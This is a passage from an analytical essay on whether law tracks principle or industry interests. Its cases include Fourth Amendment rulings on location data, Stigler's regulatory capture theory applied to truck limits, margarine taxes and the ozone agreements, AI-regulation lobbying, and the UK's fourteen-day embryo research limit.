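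Lessig himself described a further difficulty with translation in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). He imagines a program that the government sends to every computer to look for a particular stolen document. It runs unnoticed, without slowing the computer, and reports back only if it finds the document where it shouldn't be. If the Fourth Amendment exists to spare innocent people the disturbance of a search, the program is harmless. If it exists to limit what the government can do to people it has no reason to suspect, the program has searched the whole country. Nobody had to choose between these values in 1791, because an officer who searched an innocent person's house without suspicion both disturbed the occupants and exceeded that limit. Lessig calls this a *latent ambiguity*. As with the drone ban, more than one explanation fits the rule, but here all the explanations are principles,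 so even a judge with no interests and no politics would have to choose.

### Dialled numbers and bank records

To rule for Carpenter, the Court had to deal with two of its own precedents. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), it held that a man had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the cheques and deposit slips his bank held, because he had given them to the bank voluntarily and taken the risk that it would pass them on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), Baltimore police suspected Michael Smith of making threatening calls to a robbery victim and asked the phone company to record the numbers he dialled. The Court held that this was not a search, because Smith had disclosed the numbers to the company by dialling them. Lawyers call the rule behind both cases the *third-party doctrine*.

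The Court reached its decision in Smith by small steps. Police have always used informers, and a person who confides in a false friend has no complaint under the Fourth Amendment. A bank is rather like a confidant. A telephone operator who connects a call learns the number, and Smith conceded that he would have had no case if a human operator had written it down. The Court saw no reason to decide differently just because the company had replaced the operator with a machine. Each comparison is reasonable, but the last case is very different from the first, since few people think of a telephone exchange as someone they confide in. Kerr defends the result by arguing that the police could always watch whom a suspect visited. That is true, but watching takes officers, and the recording device works without them.

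Kennedy wanted to extend *Miller* and *Smith* one small step further and let the police get Carpenter's records, since his phone had disclosed his location to the phone company. Roberts refused, but he didn't overrule either case. He held that location records are far more revealing than cheques and dialled numbers, and that people who can't get by without a phone don't really choose to share them. A judge starting afresh would probably not draw the line there. Precedent created path dependence in this case, because the two old rulings still governed bank records and dialled numbers after the Court stopped extending their logic.

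The latest test, the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), began with a bank robbery in Midlothian, Virginia. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a *geofence warrant*, which ordered Google to identify whose phones had been within 150 metres of the bank around the time of the crime. Google's Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within some 20 metres. Google gave the police anonymous data on 19 users, then more data on nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

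On 29 June 2026 the Court held by six votes to three that the police had carried out a search, even though they looked at only two hours of data and got it from a company. Elena Kagan's majority opinion relied mainly on *Carpenter* and ended with Brandeis, whose dissent she called "vindicated". As the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains, *Carpenter* had covered days or months of records, and the new question was whether a few hours also counted. The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Samuel Alito objected in dissent that the ruling would make no difference to Chatrie, whose conviction the lower courts had upheld partly because the police relied on the warrant in good faith. He added that Google had since changed how it stores the data and can no longer answer such warrants.

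Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search but disagreed with the reasoning. He asked why Chatrie had not "truly shared" his movements with Google if people do share their cheques with a bank, and whether the Court was quietly abandoning the third-party doctrine. Kagan answered that people share location data only by using their phones in ordinary ways. But people also use bank accounts in ordinary ways, so Gorsuch seems to have the stronger argument. The two kinds of record do differ, but only in degree, and *Miller* remains law mainly because the Court has not reconsidered it.

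### The judges' politics

In *The Supreme Court and the Attitudinal Model* (1993), the political scientists Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth argue that justices vote by comparing the facts of a case with their own political attitudes, then cite text and precedent in their opinions to justify the vote. Justices can do this because they hold office for life, answer to no higher court and choose most of their cases. Inferring the attitudes from the votes would make the theory circular, so Segal and Albert Cover had earlier scored each justice's ideology from newspaper editorials written at the time of the nomination. The scores closely matched the justices' later votes on civil liberties.

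For search cases, the simplest version of the model predicts that liberal justices will side with the suspect and conservative justices with the police. Here is how that prediction compares with the three most recent rulings, with the justices grouped as commentators usually do.

| Ruling | Liberals for the suspect | Conservatives for the suspect | Votes predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kyllo* (2001) | 3 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
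| *Carpenter* (2018) | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| *Chatrie* (2026) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 9 |

Predicting votes from the justices' politics gets 20 of 27 right. Guessing that every justice would side with the suspect gets 16. So politics matters, but it predicts *Kyllo* badly. Scalia and Clarence Thomas, the two most conservative members of the Court, voted for the marijuana grower along with David Souter, Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Stephen Breyer. Stevens, probably the most liberal, voted for the police with William Rehnquist, Sandra Day O'Connor and Kennedy. In *Carpenter*, Roberts was the only conservative who sided with the suspect, joining Ginsburg, Breyer, Kagan and Sonia Sotomayor against Kennedy, Thomas, Alito and Gorsuch. In *Chatrie*, Roberts, Brett Kavanaugh and Gorsuch sided with the suspect, while Alito, Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett dissented.

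Segal and Spaeth could fairly reply that three famous cases are a poor sample and that they meant to predict votes over the whole docket. They could also say that Scalia's attitudes included a strong feeling about homes. That may be true, but an attitude that applies to everyone's home, including a drug grower's, is hard to distinguish from a principle.

Gorsuch's votes are better evidence than the totals. His dissent in *Carpenter* counts in the table as a vote for the police. But he wrote there that Harlan's test and the third-party doctrine were both mistakes, that a person's phone data might be that person's property under the amendment, and that Carpenter's lawyers had failed to make this argument. Chatrie's lawyers put it at the start of their brief, and Gorsuch voted for Chatrie on that ground. His 2026 vote was predictable from his 2018 reasons but not from his 2018 vote alone. He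 treated like cases alike, as the first of the five tests requires, even though he changed sides. Thomas's vote is also less informative than it looks, since he joined only the part of Alito's dissent that said the Court should not have taken up the question.

This principle may attract judges of different politics for a simpler reason. *Police must obtain a warrant when seeking sweep of cellphone location data* (Fritze, 2026) quotes Chatrie's lawyers warning that the government could draw a geofence around a church, a political rally or a gun shop. Kagan's examples include an abortion clinic and a gun show. Nearly everyone would object to the police watching at least one of these places, so the rulings may rest partly on what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement.

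Politics is also likely to matter most at the Supreme Court, because it mostly takes cases on which the lower courts disagree. Cases in which the principle gives a clear answer seldom get that far. In Chatrie's case, for example, the full appeals court split seven to seven on whether there had been a search.

### The air above a chicken farm

New devices also caused problems in property law. Under an old common-law maxim, whoever owns the soil owns everything above it, up to the heavens. Thomas Lee Causby and his wife raised chickens beside an airfield near Greensboro, North Carolina, that military aircraft used during the Second World War. Bombers came in 67 feet above the house, and frightened chickens died flying into the walls, until the Causbys gave up the business. They sued for compensation, arguing that the government had taken their property.

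In *United States v. Causby* (1946), William Douglas wrote for a five-to-two majority that the maxim "has no place in the modern world", because it would make every flight across the continent a trespass against countless landowners. But he also held that landowners own as much of the air above their land as they can use along with the ground, and that flights are a taking if they are so low and frequent that they spoil the use of the land. Black dissented again, joined by Harold Burton, and would have left the problem to Congress.

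One can describe this as translation. The maxim protected people's use of their land, and while nobody could fly, it made no practical difference whether they also owned the air a mile up. Douglas kept the protection for land use but dropped the ownership of the air high above it. But Congress had already declared the navigable air open to the public, the airlines needed it, and no court was going to ground them. The end of the maxim is therefore weak evidence of principle, since every influence on the Court favored ending it. The compensation is much better evidence, because to award it the Court had to side with two chicken farmers against the government over its military flights, less than a year after the end of the war.

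## How much did affected industries shape rules on new products?

Federal judges serve for life, so they could side with two chicken farmers without risking their jobs. Legislators have to win elections, and an industry that fears a new product can offer them votes and money.

The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He treated a rule as a product that political parties sell. Only the state can take people's money or forbid them to trade, and an industry can get the use of that power in exchange for votes, campaign funds and work for the party.

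An industry might want a subsidy, fixed prices, a barrier against new competitors, or control over the products that compete with its own. Stigler thought a subsidy was usually the least attractive, because newcomers would enter the industry to share it. His example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year. Refiners would have been just as happy with half that sum in cash, except that they would have had to split it with every new refinery. He also remarked that butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread.

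Voters put up with rules like the oil quota because they elect one representative to decide every issue. Stigler thought they would reject the quota if they could vote on it alone. But it costs each of them little, so few study it, while the refiners care about it a great deal. A representative who turns down ten industries makes ten determined opponents and gets little credit from voters.

### Trucks and railroads

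Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that states set when trucks were still new. Until about 1925 trucks worked almost entirely inside cities, since neither the trucks nor the roads were good enough for long trips. By 1930 they carried an estimated 4 per cent of intercity freight, and the railroads were worried. By the early 1930s every state limited the weight of trucks. There was an obvious public reason for the limits, since heavy trucks break up roads, but they varied a lot from state to state, and Stigler tried to explain why.

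He expected higher limits where farmers owned many trucks, because farmers had political influence, and where the roads were good, because the public would worry less about damage. He expected lower limits where the average rail journey was short, because trucks took business from the railroads mainly on short hauls. He then estimated how much each factor mattered across the states, separately for four-wheel and six-wheel trucks. The figures in brackets are t-statistics, and a value below about 2 could easily be due to chance.

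| Difference between two states | Predicted effect on the limit | Four-wheel trucks | Six-wheel trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 more farm trucks per 1,000 farm workers | higher | +3,400 lb (4.0) | +4,400 lb (2.0) |
| Average rail haul 100 miles longer | higher | +2,900 lb (2.8) | +7,900 lb (3.0) |
| Ten percentage points more road with a high-quality surface | higher | +2,600 lb (3.0) | +2,500 lb (1.2) |

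All six effects have the sign Stigler predicted. Together the three variables account for half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter of it for six-wheel trucks. He wrote that all three were statistically significant, but road quality was not significant for six-wheel trucks.

The larger problem is that the results would look much the same if the legislators had cared only about safety and roads. Stigler himself treated one of the three variables, road quality, as a measure of the public's interest. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, report an objection by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter to the railroad variable. Long rail hauls may just be a sign that a state has few people spread over a large area. Heavy trucks endanger fewer people there, so a legislature might allow them even if railroads had no influence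 on it. Population density is a confound, like the one in the comparison between towns with many couriers and towns with few. Stigler could have controlled for it but didn't. An essay in ProMarket, a magazine published by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, criticizes him for running only the most basic regressions and no robustness checks.

The dates also suggest that the railroads did not originate the limits. U.S. DOT's *Comprehensive TS&W Study* (1997), a federal review of truck size and weight rules, traces the first limits to 1913, when states wanted to reduce road damage. Trucks barely competed with railroads then. An article from the free-market Cato Institute attributes state regulation of trucks and buses between 1914 and 1931 mainly to pressure and lawsuits from the railroads, but it mostly covers economic regulation of carriers. It seems likely that the states began limiting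 weight to protect their roads and that the railroads later influenced the limits.

Stigler's best evidence that railroads shaped the rules on trucks is a single sentence about Texas and Louisiana, which I find more informative than averages across forty-eight states. The two states allowed a truck to carry 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railroad stations, and 14,000 if it served only one. A truck that ran between stations competed with the train, while a truck that served one station brought freight to it. The same load does the same damage to the road in either case, so it is hard to think of an independent principle that would justify the difference.

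Shippers, like railroads, had an interest in the rules. Time magazine described a league of shippers that campaigned against a 7,000-pound limit in their state. The league raised money for the campaign and at one point had 2,000 arrested drivers out on bond. Its court cases failed, but a quiet campaign in the legislature got the limit raised to as much as 24,000 pounds.

### Who gains and who meant it

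Stigler later turned his approach into a general method, a tempting one for anyone who distrusts the stated purposes of laws. In 1975 he wrote that a policy's announced goals are sometimes unrelated or even contrary to its effects, and that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects".

Carpenter, writing in ProMarket (2021), calls the inference a logical error. In his model, a regulator wants only to protect the public and updates its beliefs sensibly as evidence comes in. Because it has years of data on the old firms and very little on the new ones, it trusts the old firms more and approves their products sooner. The old firms gain a lasting advantage that nobody designed. In the drone town, the council has watched the couriers' vans for thirty years and knows roughly how often a parcel falls off one. A cautious council would restrict the drones and leave the vans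 alone, and the couriers would profit even if they had never lobbied.

Carpenter adds that industries often oppose the rules that end up favouring them. The established drug companies had the most to gain from the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962, which made it harder for new competitors to enter, but they fought both. They may have misjudged their interests, or perhaps the cost of complying outweighed the protection. Either way, one can't infer the law's purpose from the companies' later profits. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, likewise warn that researchers across the field have often found that rules and industry interests go together but have had much more difficulty showing that one produced the other.

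A useful case is a long public fight in which the interests changed while the product stayed more or less the same.

### Yellow margarine

In 1867 the French chemist Hippolyte Mège-Mouriès found a way to make artificial butter from animal fat. It was cheaper than butter, and American dairy farmers hated it. By the mid-1880s, according to the Georgia Public Policy Foundation's *The Bitter Battle Over Bogus Butter*, 17 states regulated its packaging and labels and seven banned it. The farmers then went to Congress. Petitions listed in the Congressional Record for May 1886 asked for measures to "save the dairy interests from ruin" and, in the same sentence, to protect butter buyers from fraud. Another petition in the Record, from the American Agricultural and Dairy Association and 1,760 dairy farmers in 18 states, asked for a tax of ten cents a pound.

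Some shopkeepers did commit fraud by selling margarine, which looked like butter, at butter's higher price. Even so, some members of Congress found the bill to tax margarine ridiculous. According to Encyclopedia Dubuque, John Adams of New York proposed taxing chicken incubators too, to protect the American hen.

The U.S. Congress's *An act defining butter*, which became law on 2 August 1886, taxed margarine at two cents a pound, or 15 cents if it was imported. Manufacturers had to pay $600 a year, wholesalers $480 and shopkeepers $48. Margarine had to be packed in new wooden packages that were stamped and branded. The Commissioner of Internal Revenue could rule on whether an ingredient was harmful to health, with an appeal to a board that included the surgeons-general of the Army and the Navy. When President Grover Cleveland signed the act, he wrote that some people suspected Congress of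 using the taxing power to destroy one industry for the benefit of another. He said he would probably have refused to sign if he had been entitled to act on that suspicion, but he didn't think it was his place to look for motives beyond the bill's apparent character.

Margarine survived the two-cent tax, and the farmers returned to Congress. The bill in the Congressional Record (1901) proposed cutting the tax on uncoloured margarine to a quarter of a cent and raising it to ten cents on margarine coloured to look like butter. Congress enacted these rates in 1902. The committee report in U.S. Congress' *Oleomargarine and Other Imitation Dairy Products* argued that far too many people were paying butter prices for margarine, and that if margarine was as wholesome as its makers claimed, people would buy it in its natural colour. Supporters in Wisconsin said the way to stop the fraud was to tax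 coloured margarine until it cost shopkeepers as much as butter, so that they had no reason to cheat.

There is a good argument for taxing margarine to remove the profit from passing it off as butter, but such a tax also removes the reason for anyone to buy margarine knowingly. Someone who cared only about fraud and someone who cared only about the price of butter could therefore both have arrived at the same ten-cent tax.

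Dozens of states banned yellow margarine, and GOOD's *Watch Your Mouth* notes that others required manufacturers to dye it pink.

The courts mostly let these rules stand. New York's highest court struck down a total ban in 1885 because it forbade even honest sales, but in 1888 the US Supreme Court upheld Pennsylvania's ban in *Powell v. Pennsylvania*. Powell had sold his margarine under its own name and offered to prove that it was wholesome. The trial court wouldn't hear the evidence, and eight of the nine justices agreed that dangers to health and the risk of fraud were questions for the legislature. The pink laws went too far for the Court, which rejected New Hampshire's in 1898. But in *McCray v. United States* (1904) it upheld the ten-cent tax by six votes to three, holding that judges may not strike down a lawful tax because they suspect a bad motive for it. The president and the Supreme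 Court therefore both declined to examine the motives behind the margarine laws. They repeatedly accepted health and fraud as the reasons without checking whether those were the real ones.

### Running the tests on margarine

The clearest evidence of industry influence on the 1886 Act is that it treated similar cases differently. Dairies coloured butter too, especially in winter, when it is paler, and the Act expressly allowed them to do so without telling buyers, who could mistake it for summer butter. Imported margarine was no more deceptive than domestic margarine, but the tax on it was more than seven times as high. Exporters paid no tax and only had to brand the tub with the word "oleomargarine" in letters half an inch high, but this doesn't show that Congress thought a label was enough to protect foreign buyers, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

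The health reason for the tax is weaker than the fraud reason, because the Act already had a procedure for finding and seizing harmful margarine, and the tax also fell on harmless margarine.

The exemption for uncoloured margarine is harder to interpret. A legislator who wanted only to help dairies would have kept the two-cent tax on white margarine and added ten cents on yellow, so the cut looks like evidence of principle. But few people wanted white margarine, so the dairies gave up very little and got a law that was much easier to defend. Elster's imperfection constraint predicts this kind of small sacrifice.

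There is little evidence that legislators voted against local economic interests. George Tillman of South Carolina told the House that honest margarine tasted better than butter, but his state grew cotton, and margarine makers bought cottonseed oil.

Comparisons between places also suggest that dairies shaped the rules on margarine. The Minnesota Historical Society's *Minnesota’s Margarine Battles, 1885–1975* reports that no state kept its laws against margarine longer than Minnesota, where dairy farming was very important. In *If It's Yellow, It Must Be Butter*, Dupré (1999) uses the interest-group theory of government to ask why both the United States and Canada were so harsh, and finds that Canadian policy was stricter and lasted longer. Quebec still prohibited yellow margarine when she wrote, and it seems unlikely that this was because its shoppers were much easier to fool than Vermont's.

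The history of the margarine tax is the best evidence of industry influence. The tax was popular in Congress for decades, and as late as 1931 the House voted 302 to 101 to amend the law again, according to Voteview. Manufacturers then used more and more oil from American crops, especially soybeans, which the Midwest grew in addition to keeping dairy cows. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Tax Reform with a Side of Margarine* explains that Midwestern delegations stopped voting as a bloc, and Congress repealed the taxes in 1950. Yellow margarine still looked as much like butter as it ever had, and families had spent years kneading yellow dye into white margarine at home, presumably without deceiving anyone. During the repeal debate, Cecil White of California said both sides admitted it was an economic fight in which each was looking after itself.

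When Congress dropped the tax, it kept rules against deception. Packages of yellow margarine still had to carry a clear label, and a restaurant that served it had to tell its customers and either label each portion or cut it into triangles. This more or less separates the two causes, since the rules needed to prevent fraud outlasted the dairy coalition and the tax, which only the dairies needed, did not. The ATF, a US federal agency whose laboratory goes back to the 1886 Act, gives both motives in its own history. It says the dairy industry feared that dealers would pass margarine off as butter and also wanted to protect its market share. The dairy lobby prefers the first explanation, and NMPF's *Dairy Defined* (2020) describes the Act as an ancestor of the system that keeps American food safe and says that everyone should be thankful for it.

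I think the dairies chose the remedy and kept it in force for 64 years, though they did not invent the fraud it addressed. Their influence was large, but smaller than Stigler's theory predicts, because without the fraud they would have had no respectable way to ask for the remedy.

### Senators and strip mines

Sam Peltzman, who worked out Stigler's theory mathematically, wrote in a retrospective (discussed in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022) that the theory fits the rules on trucks and occupational licences but does not fit the environmental rules of the 1970s well. Those environmental rules put costs on powerful industries, which opposed them.

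In *Capture and Ideology in the Economic Theory of Politics* (1984), Joseph Kalt and Mark Zupan examined one such rule, a 1977 law that required coal companies to restore land after strip mining. They tried to explain senators' votes using measures of what the law would cost coal producers and their customers in each state, and how much other people there would benefit from restored land. They added a measure of ideology based on each senator's rating from the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group. Because such a rating partly reflects what a senator's state wants, they first removed whatever the state's characteristics could explain. The economic interests mattered, but the remaining part of the rating improved the predictions a great deal. Senators seemed to be voting partly on their own convictions, or at least on something that the measures of their constituents' interests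 left out.

Peltzman answered in the same year that interests might also explain the part of senators' votes that had looked like ideology. A senator serves the people who elect him, and they can differ a lot from the state's average resident in income, occupation and region. If a researcher measures these supporters badly, their interests end up in the unexplained part of his votes and look like ideology. Peltzman's answer also applies to comparisons of two senators from the same state if they belong to different parties. They face the same voters and often vote differently, but different people elected them.

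This is the truck problem in reverse. Stigler left out population density, so his railroad variable could have captured a concern for safety. Kalt and Zupan could not measure every interest, so their measure of ideology could have captured some of those interests. In both cases the conclusion depends on what the researchers failed to measure, and collecting more votes of the same kind would not help. I think Kalt and Zupan have the stronger argument on strip mining because they at least tried to remove the effect of interests first, but it is hard to say how much of what remained was conviction.

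### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle, a former regulator in Washington, suggested in 1983 that lasting rules often need both conviction and interest, whereas both sides of that argument assume the two compete. His example was the laws in the American South that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported them because they disapproved of drinking on the Lord's day. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, benefited because they had no legal competition that day. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could repeat in public, and the bootleggers could help with campaign expenses, without the two groups needing to meet.

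In Elster's examples, an interested party has to come up with its own impartial argument and then live with the consequences. In Yandle's story, the bootlegger doesn't have to argue, because somebody sincere is already doing it for him. This makes the stated reasons even harder to use as evidence, because they are honest and still leave out half of the explanation.

The Montreal Protocol, the international agreement to protect the ozone layer, is a good case because the principle behind it was so strong. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, an American chemical company, made about a quarter of the world's supply. It promised to stop making them if good evidence of harm appeared, but spent the next decade disputing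 the evidence and opposing further rules. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following year DuPont backed international limits. In September 1987 governments signed the protocol, which committed them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

Self-interest could easily explain DuPont's change of position. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin margins. The substitutes would be more expensive and harder for small rivals to make, but customers had little reason to buy them while CFCs remained legal. An American law also seemed likely, and if there had to be limits, DuPont preferred ones that bound its European competitors too.

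Commercial interest alone does not easily explain the timing. DuPont could have made the same calculation in 1980, but it was then helping to organise the industry against regulation. By 1986 the evidence about ozone had changed, and with it the chance of a law. In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman told three senators that the science did not justify stopping production. A scientific panel then reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and before the end of the month the company announced that it would phase CFCs out. DuPont did have a commercial interest, but it seems to have acted on it only once the scientific evidence was strong enough.

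DuPont's commercial interest probably explains the speed and form of the Montreal Protocol more than its existence. Most of the exceptions also have reasons unrelated to that interest. Developing countries, for example, got ten more years to comply, and they had used very little of the CFCs. If another company had owned the substitutes, governments would probably have reached a similar rule later and after more of a fight, though this is a guess because there is no second case to compare.

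### Rules for AI models

AI companies' requests to regulators are unusually well documented. The European Commission's first draft of the EU AI Act, in 2021, sorted systems by what people use them for, with strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring. This approach did not suit general-purpose models, which people can use for nearly anything. In 2022 OpenAI sent European officials a paper, later released under freedom-of-information rules, arguing that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself but could be used in high-risk ways. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France had a promising new model company, Mistral, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral, owned shares in it and campaigned against the rules.

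The final Act imposes binding duties on makers of general-purpose models, so the three governments lost on the main point. But, as OpenAI had asked, it doesn't treat these models as high-risk. It also reserves the heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. At the time, this threshold covered the largest American models and probably no European one.

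The documents show what the companies wanted and what they got, and the two match in places, which will remind a suspicious reader of the mayor's cousin and his drone. The documents do not show what the Act would have contained if the companies had said nothing. Somebody who cared only about safety would also start with the largest models and would also need a numerical threshold. OpenAI's argument about GPT-3 was sensible too, and a disinterested official might have accepted it on its merits.

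The same difficulty affects the delay that followed. The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI inside products such as machinery. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission justified the delay by saying, correctly, that the technical standards companies would need were late. But in July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had also publicly asked for a two-year pause.

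Carpenter and David Moss distinguish the capture that Stigler described, where firms use a rule against competitors, from a "corrosive" kind, where firms weaken a rule that serves the public. Carpenter says that diagnosing corrosive capture first requires good independent grounds for thinking the rule serves the public, as there are for tobacco. Those grounds are thinner for high-risk AI duties that nobody has yet applied. A better test will come when the standards are ready, because if the duties were postponed because the standards were late, the new dates should hold.

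In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm and exposed them to lawsuits if they didn't. OpenAI had opposed it, while Anthropic had asked for changes and then given it lukewarm support. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. It too applies only to models above a size threshold, and its heaviest duties fall only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. So model size can't have been his whole objection to SB 1047.

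SB 53 requires much less of the companies than the earlier bill did. They mainly have to publish safety plans, which the leading ones were already doing, and report serious incidents. That fits Stigler's theory. But between the two bills Newsom had also asked a group of academics for advice, and their report recommended much of what SB 53 contains, so the second bill was better argued as well as less demanding.

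## Is the fourteen-day limit on embryo research a principle or a compromise?

Many defenders of the fourteen-day limit on human embryo research believe that something morally important happens to an embryo at about that point. By contrast, nobody thinks that a company becomes dangerous on the day its revenue passes $500 million, though that number is also a legal threshold. Industry had little to do with the embryo limit, since hardly anybody was making money from embryo research when a British committee proposed it in 1984.

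Researchers in the United Kingdom may keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for 14 days after fertilisation, or until a structure called the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. Time the embryo spends frozen doesn't count towards the 14 days. No licence can permit a longer period, and a scientist who breaks the limit can go to prison for up to ten years. Many other countries have copied the rule.

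### What happens at two weeks

A fertilised egg becomes a hollow ball of cells after about five days. Only a small cluster inside the ball can become the body, while the rest forms the placenta and other supporting tissue. The ball burrows into the womb between about one and two weeks after fertilisation. By around day 15 the cluster has flattened into a disc, and a line of thickened cells called the primitive streak appears on it. Cells move inwards through the streak and sort themselves into the three layers from which every organ grows.

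Before the streak appears, the disc can still split into two, and each half can become a baby, so some philosophers conclude that the embryo is not yet an individual. If an embryo on day 10 could still become two sisters, it is hard to say which of them it was. Once the streak has formed, splitting is normally impossible, so there is one individual who might have a claim to protection. A separate argument is that a 14-day-old embryo cannot feel pain or anything else, because the central nervous system only begins to form at around 22 days.

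Both arguments have weaknesses, and some supporters of the rule have described them clearly. Blackshaw and Rodger (2021), in *Why we should not extend the 14-day rule*, note that conjoined twins may, very rarely, arise as late as day 21, which would support a slightly later limit. But Gonzalo Herranz proposed in 2013 that identical twins separate when the fertilised egg first divides. If he is right, which nobody has established, the argument from twinning would support a limit of about a day. Blackshaw and Rodger also doubt that the ability to split matters so much, since the vast majority of embryos never do. Something that can split may still be one individual, as a flatworm is even if it would survive being cut in half. They also cite researchers who think some experience of pain may be possible from 12 weeks, which is earlier than most previous estimates but long after day 14.

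### Sixteen members and three dissents

The fourteen-day limit predates the committee that made it famous. In 1979 the Ethics Advisory Board, which advised the US government on research with embryos outside the body, concluded that such research could be acceptable if nobody kept an embryo alive for more than 14 days, because an embryo has normally finished implanting by then. The board said the embryo deserved profound respect, though not necessarily the full rights of a person. Kheriaty recounts in *On Embryo-Destructive Research* that the board's charter ran out before it had approved any project, but the law still required its approval, so the US government could not fund such research until 1993. Kheriaty opposes embryo research, but his account of this episode is not in dispute.

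Britain took up the question in 1982, four years after the birth of Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). The government appointed a committee of sixteen under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its members included doctors, lawyers, social workers and a theologian, but only one research embryologist, Anne McLaren, who had spent years growing mouse embryos. McLaren explained the biology to the others and argued for the primitive streak as the marker.

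Outside bodies also proposed limits to the committee. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested 17 days, when it thought early neural development began. The British Medical Association suggested 14. The Medical Research Council and others wanted research to stop when implantation ends.

The committee's 1984 report is unusually frank about how it got from these proposals to a rule. The committee declined to say when life or personhood begins and asked instead how people ought to treat an embryo. It conceded that development is continuous and that biology offers no single stage after which researchers must stop. But the members agreed that they had to make a precise decision "in order to allay public anxiety". They said they chose the streak because it marks the start of individual development, and noted that this also fitted the views of those who preferred the end of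 implantation. Since most authorities put the streak at about day 15, the committee recommended stopping a day earlier.

All sixteen members agreed that the human embryo should have some protection in law, but they disagreed about what that meant. Three members, Madeline Carriline, John Marshall and Jean Walker, signed a dissent opposing all research that would destroy an embryo. They argued that it is wrong to create something that could become a person and then deliberately destroy it. Four others accepted research on embryos left over from fertility treatment but would not let scientists create embryos for the purpose. That left a majority of nine to seven for allowing scientists to create embryos for research.

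Parliament was at least as divided. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have banned embryo research. The bill failed only because its opponents used up the available time. Scientists then set up a voluntary licensing body that kept to the 14-day limit, and supporters of research founded a campaign group called Progress. Some supporters also began to call the embryo a "pre-embryo" before the primitive streak appears. David Davies, who had sat on the Warnock committee, accused them in a letter to *Nature* of manipulating words.

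When the government brought in its own bill, it gave Parliament a choice between banning embryo research and allowing it for up to 14 days. In April 1990, days before the vote, a London team announced the first pregnancies from embryos tested to avoid an inherited disease. MPs voted 364 to 193 to allow research, and the limit became part of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990.

### Warnock's account and Hare's complaint

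Warnock never claimed that the number followed from a theory. She thought argument alone could not settle the moral disagreement over embryos, but that people still wanted some barrier that scientists must not cross. Her committee had to recommend a law that people with incompatible views could live with, and that law needed a limit inspectors could check. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her explanation that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records". She accepted that the number could have been slightly different, but denied that the committee had chosen it at random.

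A two-kilogram limit on drones would also be slightly arbitrary, but the council can judge roughly where to set it by considering safety, which rules out a limit of two tonnes. The aim of protecting embryos gives much less guidance on where to set a limit. Carriline and her colleagues accepted that embryos deserve protection and concluded that the limit should be zero.

R. M. Hare, an Oxford moral philosopher, thought that moral questions have better and worse answers, and that a public inquiry should find the best arguments and follow them. He criticised the Warnock committee for instead looking for conclusions that most of its members could sign, and for giving too little reasoning for them. Hare would have asked whose interests were at stake. If scientists make an embryo only for an experiment, banning the experiment does not benefit that embryo, because without the experiment it would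 never have existed. So Hare saw no special objection to creating embryos for research, the practice that split the committee nine to seven.

Hare's description of the report is fair, and Warnock would have accepted much of it. Hare's alternative is less convincing as advice to a committee, because a report he wrote would have contained one consistent argument, but no one else might have signed it.

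The committee's members may have extended their shared value to a new case and bargained only over the number of days. Or they may have settled on a limit that could pass and then written a justification for it.

The evidence that the committee extended a value is strongest for its decision to set a limit at all. No laboratory in 1984 could keep a human embryo alive for 14 days, so scientists gave up no work they could then do by accepting the rule. People who cared only about research could have asked for no limit. Like the future Western states that George Mason spoke up for in 1787, embryos can't threaten anybody. But the embryos' defenders could, as the 238 votes for Powell's bill showed, so the committee also had good tactical reasons to offer protection.

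The evidence that the justification came after the choice is strongest for the number of days. The American board had already chosen 14 days, and the British Medical Association had recommended it to the committee. The board relied on implantation and the committee mainly on the primitive streak. They arrived at the same number partly because implantation ends at about the time the streak appears, and partly because the number had an appeal of its own. The committee noticed the coincidence in timing and welcomed it.

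The agreement was close to what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement, except that the dissenters never joined it. It was also partly a compromise, since researchers could study embryos for two weeks and their opponents won a law that made going further a crime. McLaren probably thought the primitive streak mattered as a marker in itself. Other members may have valued it mainly as a respectable reason to stop somewhere.

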